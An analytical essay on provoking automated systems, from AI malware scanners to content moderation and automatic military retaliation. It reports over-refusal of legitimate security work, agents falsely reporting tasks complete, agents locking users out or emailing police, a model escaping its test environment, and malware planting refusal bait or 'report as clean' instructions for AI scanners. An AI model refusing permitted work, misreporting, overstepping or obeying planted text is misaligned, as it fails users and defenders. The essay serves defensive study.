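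The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused 21.8% of requests that stated the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. The statements themselves were probably responsible for much of this second difference, because the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers removed them from the same requests. People who want help with a real attack often claim to be security researchers, so models may have learned to refuse requests that make such claims more often. Some of the remaining difference might be because students mentioned their authority when asking for something sensitive.

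A provoker can exploit these false positives by filling a malicious file with alarming vocabulary, which takes almost no effort. An analyst who gives the file to a model passes on those words as well. Telling an AI agent that it is an authorised defender might even increase the risk of refusal.

Automated agents are also less able to recover from a refusal than a person, who can rephrase the request. An agent may stop, or report the task as complete when it isn't. If an agent makes five requests during an investigation, each with an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.878⁵, or about 48%. In practice refusals cluster around certain tasks, so the chance would be lower for an agent that only reads logs and probably higher for one that analyses malware.

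The three models in the study date from 2024, and their successors may behave differently. In *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece on Cisco Talos's blog, Bianco (2026) argues that the newest models have stronger security skills but also tighter guardrails. Making a model reason for longer doesn't reliably help. Cisco Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found that higher settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses (*Sorry, I can't help with that*, Cisco Talos newsletter, August 2026).

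### Attempts against real systems

The simplest trigger was a test string that always made Claude refuse. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published it so that developers could test how their applications cope when a model breaks off in the middle of a reply, without having to write something dangerous. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains how an attacker could misuse the string by placing it anywhere Claude might read, such as a support ticket, a log file or a shared chat.

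One copy of the string could halt a whole session, because many applications send the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message. Every later request then contained the string and failed until someone removed it. Frichette considers this a risk in how companies connect Claude to untrusted text, not a flaw in Claude itself. The string worked as documented, so there was no detection error, and an attacker did not need to experiment to learn how the model would respond.

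Frichette notes that the technique has appeared in malware. A user whose messages go through an automated compliance check could also avoid scrutiny by putting the string in a message to stop the check. By May 2026 Anthropic had disabled the string.

In June a series of malicious packages called Hades appeared on PyPI, a public library of Python code. According to SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions*, the security firm Socket found 37 malicious files across 19 packages aimed at users of bioinformatics software. The malware stole passwords and access keys from developers' computers. Zscaler ThreatLabz's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026), which covers the wider campaign, reports that the attackers had begun including text designed to get past AI scanners.

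ESET's *GuardBreaker*, a September 2026 post by the security firm, summarises what researchers found in the packages. Fake system instructions and material likely to trigger a model's safety policies were placed ahead of the malicious code. This is baiting, because it tries to set off a guardrail. Another passage told any model reading the file to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean, which is ordinary evasion. The attackers may have used both because they didn't know which models would read the files.

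ESET's post is mainly about a script that UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, used against a target in Ukraine. It was meant to install a program that brings in further malware. One of its comments contained a request for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. Computers ignore comments when they run a script, so the request had no effect on the attack itself. ESET believes the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

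These cases are much better evidence of intent than most wartime records, because a request for nuclear weapons advice in a program that installs malware has no obvious purpose except to influence the person or automated system that reads the file.

Finding planted text in a file shows that somebody thought it might work, but it is harder to establish whether the text worked. Ferreira (2026), in *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, states in the headline that scanners skip the malicious code. Zscaler ThreatLabz and ESET are more careful and describe what the text was meant to do. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, likewise calls the Ukrainian case an attempt.

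Fetterman reports that Cisco Talos collected 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026, from four families whose authors had added text aimed at AI models. In tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. The 35% figure is not a rate of provoked refusals, because the planted text took several forms. The earliest family, for example, carried a comment assuring AI models that the script was harmless and only generated prime numbers. At least four different authors later copied that comment word for word into nine other scripts.

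Adding a comment takes almost no effort, so it can be worthwhile even with a 35% success rate. The main drawback for the attacker is the risk of discovery. Fetterman points out that the text has to be in plain language for a model to read it, so defenders can always search for it. A nuclear weapons request in a short script might lead an alert analyst to the malware.

### After a refusal

The damage from a provoked refusal depends on what the surrounding system does next. The table compares three policies for a scanner that has refused to finish reading a file.

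| What the system does after a refusal | If the bait is in malware | If the bait is in a harmless file |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the file through (fails open) | The malware gets past the scanner | Little happens |
| Stops the file (fails closed) | The system blocks the malware | Legitimate work stops |
| Sends the file to a person | The malware waits for review | The review queue grows |

The bait comment in the Ukrainian script makes sense only if the scanner fails open or the reviewers are easy to overload. If the scanner fails closed, the comment would have been a mistake, because the scanner would have blocked a file that it might otherwise have passed.

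Failing closed can help a different attacker, one who wants to block something legitimate. Suppose a company's scanner holds back any software update that it refuses to read. Someone who wants to delay an urgent security fix could add a harmless-looking file, with text that makes the scanner refuse, to a project the company relies on. The scanner would then hold back the fix, leaving the company exposed to the flaw. Similarly, if an AI help desk answers questions using customers' old tickets, one ticket with planted text might stop it from answering anyone who asks about the same problem.

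Human review avoids both outcomes but takes time. Cisco Talos's newsletter warns that waiting for a person may give an intruder enough time to complete the attack. ESET similarly argues that attackers could steer AI agents towards actions that need human approval. The Stick program overloaded human analysts in a similar way 25 years earlier, by producing more alarms than they could read.

An unprovoked refusal in July 2026 illustrates how refusals can delay defenders. Bianco recounts that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked the commercial model it normally used to help investigate, but it refused. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run themselves with fewer restrictions, but this delayed their response. Hugging Face had the expertise to switch quickly, which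 many organisations lack. An intruder who could provoke such a refusal would gain at least the same delay, and possibly a longer one.

### Agents that report users or lock them out

A refusal leaves the user no worse off than if the model weren't there, provided that nobody was relying on the model. An agent that can send emails or change passwords can do more harm. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour published in May 2025, describes tests in which users appeared to be doing something seriously wrong. When the model had access to a command line and its instructions encouraged it to take initiative, it often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if users gave the agent incomplete or misleading information.

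More than one model behaves this way. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues staged cases of misconduct for agents built on models from several developers. How often the agents reported the misconduct to outsiders varied widely between model families. Agents reported more often when instructed to act morally, and less often when tasks were more complicated or alternatives to reporting were more obvious.

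In one sense, these experiments already show that planted evidence can trigger a report, because the researchers invented the misconduct and wrote the incriminating files. But they also controlled the agent's instructions, its tools and everything else it could read. A provoker would usually control much less, perhaps a single email or uploaded document, and the target's genuine records might contradict it. A more realistic test would add one forged document to a set of genuine files and measure how often the agent acts on it. Barnes's tests of security agents come fairly close to this because they planted misleading text in the evidence, but they examined a different kind of response.

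The deployer controls several of the conditions that such an attack needs. An agent without access to outside email can't write to a journalist, and one whose instructions don't encourage bold action seems less likely to try. If those conditions are present, the provoker could choose the victim by naming a particular employee in the forged document. The precision of the response would then be zero, as it was in the eBay lockout, but the harm could last much longer. An administrator can restore a locked account in minutes, and a platform can likewise reverse a mistaken ban, but an email accusing someone of fraud may start an investigation that continues after the agent's mistake is discovered.

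## Baiting content moderation

The malware authors who planted requests for weapons advice had to guess how an AI model would react. Social media moderation is easier to trigger, because platforms accept complaints from strangers and often act on them automatically. Someone who wants to silence a critic can file false complaints or plant content that the platform's software is designed to catch. The platform then removes the critic's posts or suspends the account. The critic is the bystander in this case, and may lose an audience that took years to build.

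### False reports

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, defines mass reporting as coordinated abuse of its reporting system to get accounts or content wrongly removed, "typically with the intent of silencing people".

In one of the best-documented campaigns, a network in Vietnam falsely reported activists and other critics of the government, according to Gleicher (2021) in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*. Its members worked mainly from real and duplicate accounts and sent hundreds of complaints against their targets, in some cases thousands. Many also impersonated their targets and then reported the genuine accounts as fakes, so moderators had to work out which profile was the copy. Meta removed the network, but Gleicher did not name its organisers or say how many critics had lost their accounts. In 2023 Meta removed a network in Bolivia that had mass-reported opposition figures.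 The company linked it to the government and the ruling party, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023).

Such a campaign looks to the platform like many people independently objecting to the same account. YouTube says that human reviewers examine a reported video before the company decides whether to remove it. But Meta has suspended accounts automatically, as it did in Serbia in January 2026, when a journalists' association recorded at least 12 attacks on the Instagram accounts of independent media in about three weeks.

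ARTICLE 19's *Serbia*, a joint statement by press freedom groups, describes two ways attackers got Meta to suspend the accounts of journalists and news outlets. Dozens of fake profiles filed false reports against two photojournalists. Other attackers sent news outlets thousands of fake followers, and Meta suspended the outlets for unusual activity. A surge of fake followers often means the owner bought them to look popular, but an attacker can buy them too. While the news site Radar was missing from Instagram, someone set up a fake account in its name.

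The Serbian targets got their accounts back by contacting Meta's support team directly. SHARE Foundation's *Instagram sabotage* describes an earlier wave of attacks on protesting students in November 2025. The foundation, a digital rights group, reported the attacks through an international helpline, and Meta restored the suspended accounts the same day. Targets with good connections can evidently recover quickly, but a student with 200 followers and no such contacts would probably have to rely on the ordinary appeal form.

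Targets usually see only the suspension, so they can't tell a reporting campaign from an ordinary mistake. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* reports that Ethiopian TikTok creators, including one with 5.4 million followers, blamed mass reporting for a run of suspensions and removals in 2026. They may be right, but only TikTok can see who complained. Meta's findings on Vietnam are stronger evidence because the company could examine the complaints.

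### False copyright notices

One person can get material removed with a false copyright notice, because American law gives platforms a strong reason to act on it. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a platform is generally not liable for its users' copyright violations if it promptly removes material when a copyright holder complains. The complainant doesn't have to prove anything in court first.

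YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019), a lawsuit against Christopher Brady of Omaha, Nebraska, explains how people exploit the site's copyright takedown process. A takedown notice has to identify the video, give contact details and declare that the information is accurate. YouTube screens notices for fraud, but if one looks genuine, it removes the video and gives the uploader a "strike". Uploaders with three or more strikes generally lose their account, along with any advertising income.

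In January 2019 Brady used several false identities to claim ownership of four videos, two by Kenzo and two by ObbyRaidz, who both ran channels about the video game Minecraft. YouTube removed the videos and issued strikes. Brady then demanded $150 from ObbyRaidz and $300 from Kenzo, with a discount for paying in bitcoin, and threatened to file more notices if they refused. The threat was credible because YouTube's rule was public and both victims knew what another strike could do. YouTube restored the videos and removed the strikes after the victims publicised the fraud, which it had not known about until then.

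The formal remedy is a counter-notification. The uploader explains why the removal was wrong, gives a name, address and telephone number, and agrees that the complainant may sue. YouTube forwards all this to the complainant, who has ten business days to show that a court case has begun. Otherwise, YouTube restores the video. A takedown notice that takes a few minutes to write can therefore keep a video offline for two weeks, even if the uploader responds immediately and makes no mistakes.

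A counter-notification also gives the accuser the target's address. In the summer of 2019 Brady sent four false notices against a third channel, Cxlvxn, whose owner filed a counter-notification on 4 July. On 10 July the owner reported a "swatting" attack, in which someone makes a false emergency call to send armed police to an address. YouTube inferred from the timing that Brady was responsible. If so, Brady baited YouTube with false notices to get the owner's address, then used it to provoke a police response.

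The table shows YouTube's published figures on abuse of its copyright tools for July to December 2023. Anyone can use the public web form, but YouTube restricts access to the other two tools.

| Tool | Requests YouTube judged abusive | Requests that led to removal | Removals the uploader contested by counter-notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 6.17% | 86.30% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 0.96% | 94.93% | 1.8% |
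| Enterprise Webform | 0.00% | 98.60% | 1.5% |

The rate for the web form was somewhat higher in the first half of 2021, at 8.6%, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. In 2025 it was still above 6%. These figures include only the attempts that YouTube's reviewers caught. The true rate is probably higher, because a notice that fools the reviewers, as Brady's did, is recorded as an ordinary removal.

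Counter-notifications aren't a reliable guide to abuse either. YouTube accepted fewer than a quarter of them, since it rejects any that omit a legal detail or fail to explain why the uploader may use the material. Some uploaders with a good case may have failed because they filled in the form badly, and others may not have filed one because they wanted to keep their address private.

YouTube is especially careful about who can use Content ID, which compares uploads with reference files from copyright holders and can make claims automatically. Content ID made more than a billion claims in the same six months. One bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. A news channel once uploaded public-domain footage of a Mars rover as its own and ended up making claims against NASA, which had filmed it. That was apparently an accident, but it shows how much damage a malicious user could do.

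Meta has a similar problem. In Albania, where protests against a luxury coastal resort grew into a movement against the government, dozens of protest-related accounts lost posts or disappeared in the summer of 2026. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania's Flamingo Revolution* attributes most of the cases it documented to coordinated copyright complaints. The group, which tracks online censorship, says one person who filed complaints admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts.

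Meta acknowledged on 4 September that it had removed some of the accounts by mistake. But SafeJournalists Network's *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts* notes that the company did not say how many accounts it had wrongly removed, what caused the errors or whether abusive complaints had contributed. The European Federation of Journalists' statement *Albania*, issued later that month, warns that nobody has verified who was behind the activity or shown that all the cases had the same cause. If the report about the paid filer is accurate, it is good evidence of baiting in one case and weaker evidence about the rest.

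### Planted messages

A provoker can also make the target's own account look guilty. Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended*, an investigation by a Bangladeshi research group, describes five journalists and activists whose Facebook accounts Meta suspended on 21 and 22 May 2026. Each had just received messages from a stranger. The pattern, which Dismislab pieced together from interviews and online tutorials, went as follows:

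1. A stranger contacted the target, often asking for help, and opened a conversation on Messenger.
2. The stranger sent a long message containing language about sexual services or human exploitation, which Meta's rules prohibit.
3. The stranger withdrew the message before the target could read it properly or take a screenshot, and often repeated this several times.
4. The stranger reported the conversation to Meta.
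5. Meta suspended the target's account, in some cases within minutes.

The description of the fourth step comes from the tutorials, since the victims could not see whether anyone had reported them. Meta's system would presumably have found a real violation in the conversation and attributed it to the wrong person. Meta's rules allow the company to remove accounts for interacting with prohibited content, so the recipient of an unwanted message could look like a participant.

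Dismislab found about a dozen videos teaching the technique, but it could not establish that the messages caused the suspensions or that AI was involved. Meta did not answer its questions. Still, five people described much the same sequence within two days, which makes coincidence unlikely. A Facebook network that supports Bangladesh's former ruling party claimed responsibility for a wider campaign of takedowns, but Dismislab could not verify this.

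In March 2026 Meta had announced an expansion of its AI enforcement. It said its AI systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Even if both claims were true, the systems could still have failed to protect these five people, because an error rate measured on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how the systems handle messages designed to cause errors.

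The targets had trouble recovering their accounts because Meta did not tell them which message had broken the rules. One target, the journalist Zyma Islam, regained her account, but Meta suspended it again on 30 June after another message from the same profile. She recovered it on 10 July. Two of the activists had not recovered their accounts when Dismislab published its findings, although one of them had paid for a verified account, which is supposed to come with better support.

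### Images that match a banned one

Many platforms check uploaded pictures against databases of known child sexual abuse material. An ordinary digital fingerprint, or hash, changes completely if a single pixel changes, so anyone could evade the check by cropping a picture slightly. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which are meant to stay the same when someone resizes or lightly edits a picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the most common perceptual hash.

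In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on their way from an iPhone to its iCloud storage service, using a perceptual hash called NeuralHash. It works in three steps:

1. The phone shrinks the picture to a standard size and passes it through a neural network, which produces 128 numbers describing its visual features.
2. Multiplying these by a fixed table of numbers reduces them to 96.
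3. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number a 0, which gives a fingerprint of 96 bits.

The fingerprint of a picture x is h(x) = sign(W·f(x)), where f is the neural network and W is the fixed table. An attacker starts with a harmless picture x and a fingerprint t from the banned list, and looks for a hard-to-notice change δ such that h(x + δ) = t. There are 2⁹⁶ possible fingerprints, too many to find a match by guessing, but an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way to adjust each pixel to bring the 96 numbers in W·f(x) closer to the right signs, and repeat this until all the bits match.

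Apple's software already contained a copy of NeuralHash, the company's image-fingerprinting model. In August 2021, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar extracted it and published instructions for doing so. Others soon produced pairs of unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints, and Anish Athalye released a program for making them. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) confirmed that minor visual changes were enough to produce a match.

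Apple replied that the published version was not the final one. It said an account would need about 30 matches before Apple could see anything. Apple would then check the pictures with a second, secret hash on its servers, and a human reviewer would look at them before Apple reported anyone.

The threshold protects very well against accidents. If each of a user's 10,000 photos has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the expected number of false matches is 0.01, so reaching 30 by accident is practically impossible. The threshold protects much less well against a provoker, who can craft 30 pictures as easily as one and then persuade the victim to save them. The secret second hash is a better obstacle, because an attacker cannot adjust a picture to match a fingerprint without knowing how the system calculates it. Human reviewers would also clear a doctored photo of a cat, but they might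 be less reliable if the attacker had altered legal pornography with young-looking adults, especially as Apple planned to show them only low-resolution copies.

Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, so nobody found out how well these safeguards would work. Later research found further weaknesses in fingerprinting. *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (2022) showed that changing a picture alters the values behind its fingerprint fairly predictably, which let the researchers produce near-matches without a copy of the network. According to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), attackers can also efficiently forge matches for PhotoDNA and for PDQ, Meta's equivalent.

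A provoker would still need a fingerprint from the banned list. Platforms keep these lists private, and possessing the original pictures is a serious crime. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* speculates that if a PhotoDNA list leaked, attackers could flood the American reporting hotline with altered pornography, or trick chosen victims into uploading innocent-looking pictures that match. It cites no real attack. For now, forging a fingerprint is much harder than sending someone a prohibited message, which free tutorials explain how to do.

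A forged match could do far more harm than a false copyright claim. American platforms must report apparent child abuse material to a national clearing house, which passes reports to the police. Restoring the target's account would not undo the report, and a target who had been tricked into saving the picture might not know why it matched.

### Penalties for false notices

Section 512(f) of the DMCA is meant to deter people like Brady by making anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes copyright liable for damages. YouTube's form requires complainants to tick a box acknowledging this, and Brady did so every time he filed a complaint.

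Techdirt's *Guy Who Tried To Extort YouTubers With Bogus DMCA Takedowns* (2019) calls the section "effectively a dead letter" because claims under it rarely succeed. One reason is the word "knowingly". In *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a sender who honestly believed the accusation was not liable, even if the belief was unreasonable. That defence would not have protected Brady, who invented his claims. For victims of deliberate fraud, the greater obstacles are probably identifying the sender and paying for a lawsuit. YouTube traced the 15 or more online identities Brady used, but few people who post Minecraft videos could have done so, and fewer still would hire a lawyer over a $150 demand.

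Even when YouTube sued, the penalty was modest. Brady settled within two months, apologised, admitted sending dozens of false notices and agreed to pay $25,000. YouTube planned to donate the money to a non-profit, according to the digital rights group EFF (2019), so the people Brady had targeted did not receive it.

Platforms also have little incentive to challenge doubtful notices. The copyright scholar Annemarie Bridy, quoted in Stanford CIS's *YouTube's copyright strikes have become a tool for extortion*, argues that YouTube has much more to lose from angry copyright holders than from angry users. A platform could face a large lawsuit for wrongly ignoring a notice, but mostly faces complaints for wrongly removing a video.

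The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to all but the smallest platforms since February 2024, makes platforms responsible for dealing with abusive complainants. Article 23 requires a platform, after giving a warning, to suspend for a reasonable time its handling of notices from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform must consider how many unfounded notices the person has sent, what share of their notices these make up, how serious the consequences were and, if possible, what the person intended.

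Unlike section 512(f), this costs a victim nothing. But a provoker with a new email address starts again with a clean record, and a careful forgery is not "manifestly" unfounded. Article 23 covers notices about illegal content, but it may not cover complaints that someone has merely broken the platform's own rules. That could be a large gap. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms took 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms. Platforms have to publish the number of suspensions they impose under Article 23, but nobody can tell from that number how many false notices went undetected.

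### How often appeals succeed

Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to challenge a moderation decision, free of charge, through the platform's own complaints system. The platform may use software to help decide complaints, but qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which can't be fully automated. Software that reruns the original check would probably make the same mistake, but a human reviewer might ask why 5,000 empty accounts had suddenly followed a journalist.

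The Commission reports that users appealed 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, and that platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%). Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three-quarters of decisions between November 2024 and August 2025, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025).

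People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so these rates of 30% and 75% don't apply to all platform decisions. Some disputes concern the opposite error: the centre's later figures, reported by Courthouse News, include more than 1,400 cases in which platforms had refused to remove reported hate speech, and the centre overturned 70% of those refusals. None of the figures separates decisions that someone provoked from ordinary mistakes, but they show that a user with a good case has a realistic chance of winning, at least in Europe.

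The DSA does not cover users in Serbia, Albania or Bangladesh, and it did not cover the American victims of Brady's scheme. Where it does not apply, an appeal may be no more careful than the original decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to challenge a mistaken ban on Facebook or Instagram is often more AI. The Oversight Board (2026), which Meta created to review its moderation, recommended that the company let users give written reasons for an appeal and that it prioritise human review in borderline cases.

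Even a successful appeal may come too late. An activist who regains an account the day after a demonstration has lost the chance to organise it, much as the locked-out eBay bidder could log in again only after the auction. The European Media Freedom Act requires large platforms to give qualifying news organisations reasons and a chance to respond before a restriction takes effect, but most activists would not qualify.

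### Making the platform look biased

In all the campaigns described so far, the provokers seem to have wanted to silence or exploit the user. The same methods could also discredit the platform. A provoker could get Meta to suspend a popular activist during a protest, then present the suspension as proof of political bias. The provoker might even support the activist's cause, since the suspension would give the movement a grievance. This would resemble the strategy Kydd and Walter describe, with the platform in the role of the government.

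There is very little evidence that anyone does this, and none of the cases above shows signs of it. YouTube's list of common abusers includes impersonators, competitors, people protecting their reputations and people who falsely claim to have made a video first, all of whom want someone else's video removed. The Bangladeshi network that claimed responsibility for takedowns also seems unlikely to have been doing this, because someone trying to make Meta look biased would want the public to believe that Meta had acted alone.

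But such campaigns would be hard to detect. The platform would receive the same false reports and suspend the same accounts whether the provoker hoped to silence the activist or embarrass the company. Investigators would need evidence of intent, such as messages between the organisers.

The public suspects bias when a platform suspends political accounts. Sandro Gozi, an Italian member of the European Parliament, said the near-simultaneous loss of dozens of Albanian accounts could not be treated as a mere technical problem, according to a Politico report cited in InternetUA's *Meta блокує акаунти албанців, які протестують проти курорту, пов'язаного з зятем Трампа* (2026). He demanded an answer from Meta, although outsiders may have filed the complaints against the accounts.

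A suspension can produce the same suspicion when nobody appears to have provoked it. On 17 October 2026 Meta shut down the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition opposed to President Trump, for several hours during a national day of protest. Meta blamed an error by its automated systems. Common Dreams' *Fears of Big Tech Censorship Grow After Meta Suspends No Kings Instagram* (2026) reported growing fears that platforms were censoring progressive movements. *Tell Meta*, a petition by the media advocacy group Free Press, told the company that it "can't hide behind AI" and accused it of giving in to the Trump administration, but did not suggest that anyone had baited the system. If Meta's explanation is correct, an ordinary malfunction harmed its reputation in the way a provoker would have wanted.

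## Baiting military defences and automatic retaliation

Meta's mistake over No Kings lasted a few hours, but a military defence can do irreversible damage, and the bystander it hits may be another armed state. A provoker might therefore also aim to start a fight between two other parties.

### Firing back at a forged address

An August 2014 *Wired* interview with Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a programme named MonsterMind. According to the passage quoted in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014), the software would search internet traffic for patterns that suggest the beginning of a foreign cyberattack, then stop the attack from entering the country. Unlike similar programs used for decades, MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

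Snowden objected that the system could hit the wrong country. Attackers often route attacks through computers in innocent third countries and can forge the source. In SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show*, he imagines someone in China making an attack appear to come from Russia: "And then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital."

When a defence only blocks a forged address, as the national censorship systems tested by Bock and colleagues did, the harm is limited because the victim loses a connection for a few minutes. If an American defence instead counterattacked a forged address belonging to a Russian hospital, it could disable the hospital's computers while patients depend on them. Russia would see an American attack on a hospital and would not know that a forged attack had triggered it, so it might well retaliate.

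Better technical checks would solve only part of the problem. An attacker can put a false return address on a message, or can take over a hospital computer and attack from there. Requiring a complete handshake would usually expose the false address but not the hijacked computer, which really is taking part in the exchange. Investigators would probably need more time to find out who controls that computer than an automatic system allows.

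The public evidence for MonsterMind is thin. An AFP report carried by SecurityWeek attributed the programme to a leaked document and noted that the NSA had declined to comment. Zetter (2014), also writing for *Wired*, called the details "scant" and described a system still in development that could be used for retaliatory strikes. PBS News Hour presented the risk of an accidental war as Snowden's claim. None of these reports establishes that the NSA finished the system or that the system ever retaliated.

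Other leaked files give firmer evidence of automated defence. In *NSA Using Cyberattack for Defense*, Schneier quotes the researcher Ben Buchanan, who found that by 2011 the NSA was using an automated system to block 28 major categories of threat. The system could also slow an attacker's traffic or make a failed attack appear to have worked. Separately, the agency could inject responses, including malicious code, into internet traffic. The NSA therefore had many of the parts MonsterMind would need, but the passages Schneier quotes do not show that it sent malicious code without a person's approval.

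### A third party between two wary states

When insurgents provoke a government, they usually want it to mistreat the population. A provoker can also use one state's reaction to change what another state does. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, give the example of the December 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament by militants they describe as sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had sent troops to the Afghan border and was trying to suppress militant groups at home. India mobilised for war after the attack, and Musharraf moved the troops to the Indian border, which relieved the pressure on the militants.

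In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the leaders of countries A and B each simultaneously choose a hawkish action, such as moving troops to a border, or a dovish one. Being hawkish lowers a leader's payoff by c, and only that leader knows how large c is. A hawkish leader gains μ if the other side is dovish, and a dovish leader loses d if the other side is hawkish.

| | Other leader is hawkish | Other leader is dovish |
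|---|---|---|
| Hawkish leader receives | −c | μ − c |
| Dovish leader receives | −d | 0 |

If a leader thinks the other will be hawkish with probability p, the net gain from choosing the hawkish action is

μ − c + (d − μ)p.

When d is larger than μ, this gain rises with p, so fear of aggression makes a leader more aggressive. Leaders whose cost is below μ are hawkish whatever they expect, and those whose cost is above d are always dovish. Leaders whose cost is between μ and d want to match the other side.

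The model also includes an extremist in country A who knows the cost facing A's leader and wants that leader to be hawkish. The extremist can carry out a provocation that both countries see, but benefits from doing so only when A's leader is a "weak moderate", who would otherwise stay dovish but will turn hawkish out of fear. B's leader therefore takes the provocation as a sign that A is about to be hawkish, and becomes hawkish too unless he or she is dovish in all circumstances. A's leader turns hawkish because he or she expects this reaction.

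To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, let μ be 1 and d be 3, and let each leader's cost be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4. Without an extremist, each leader has a 50% chance of being hawkish. If A's leader has a cost of 2.3, the net gain from the hawkish action is 1 − 2.3 + (2 × 0.5) = −0.3, so A stays dovish. A provocation changes only what each leader expects of the other. After it, B's leader is hawkish unless the cost is above 3, a 75% chance. A's net gain becomes 1 − 2.3 + (2 × 0.75) = 0.2, so A turns hawkish.

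With these numbers, the extremist would provoke about one leader in ten, those with costs between roughly 2.1 and 2.5. The extremist's silence also does some harm, because B infers from it that A's leader is not a weak moderate. That rules out some of the leaders who would have kept the peace, so B's chance of being hawkish rises from 50% to 54%.

Provocation fails if the leader is firmly hawkish or firmly dovish. A hawkish leader would have acted anyway, so the provocation only makes the other country more aggressive. A dovish leader stays dovish while the other side turns hawkish, the worst result for the extremist. An extremist who doesn't know the leader's character can make the same mistake, especially when tension is low and neither side was likely to be hawkish. Provocation also fails if μ is larger than d, because each side then tends to back down when it expects the other to fight.

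Baliga sees this pattern in Pakistan's behaviour. According to Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012), no terrorist activity preceded the Pakistani army's attack on Indian positions at Kargil in 1999, because the army was about to do what the ISI wanted without prompting. This fits the model, but a few episodes from one rivalry are a weak test of it.

Fromkin's remedy, refusing to respond as the provoker wants, is harder to apply here. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, one leader cannot safely refuse alone, because the other is about to be hawkish. Both would have to ignore the provocation, and they have trouble agreeing to do so. Even a leader who secretly plans to attack wants the other side to stand down, so a call for calm is not evidence of peaceful intent. Domestic politics can also remove the peaceful outcome from the model, if B's leader gains enough popularity by hitting back.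 This popularity works like the penalty for restraint in Carter's appendix.

Pride may be a motive as well as fear, though the survey experiments in *Coercion and Provocation* produced only suggestive evidence that a target's resolve hardens because of honour, vengeance and reputation.

Baliga and Sjöström's formula suggests what an automatic counterattack would do, although they did not write about machines. Suppose B's system always fires back once triggered, and A's leader knows this. B is then certain to be hawkish, and in the example every leader of A with a cost below 3, or 75% of possible leaders, would turn hawkish. After an ordinary provocation, only 62.5% of possible leaders would be hawkish, because some of B's leaders might still hold back.

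If both sides automate, the exchange could continue without a decision by either leader. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an imaginary war in which drone fleets attack whenever a rival state crosses a red line. Each response crosses another line and triggers a larger response. A provoker in such a world would have to fake only the first violation, although the scenario itself involves no deliberate bait and offers no data.

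Expert judgement about real conflicts is more cautious. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which assesses how smaller wars could draw in great powers, considers it somewhat likely that autonomous weapons in proxy wars and shorter decision times will increase escalation in the near term. But it adds that AI could improve early warning, and that states fighting through proxies can deny involvement, which may slow escalation. Deniability probably helps because it gives the other side an excuse not to respond, but that excuse would not stop a system that retaliates automatically.

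### Decoys that waste ammunition

Many fake targets are meant only to draw fire. When an air-defence battery shoots at a cheap decoy drone, the deployer loses an interceptor and the attacker's armed drones have a better chance of getting through. This is baiting because the response harms the deployer more than the decoy would, though the attacker does not need the interceptor to hit anyone.

Suppose a battery has 20 interceptors, each of which always destroys its target. It could shoot down ten armed drones arriving alone. If 15 decoys arrive with them and the battery can't tell them apart, it runs out of interceptors with five targets left, and on average two of those are armed. Holding fire would save interceptors but might let more armed drones through. A battery under attack usually can't wait, as a government provoked by insurgents often can, so the remedy is to distinguish the targets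 better or to find a cheaper way to shoot them down.

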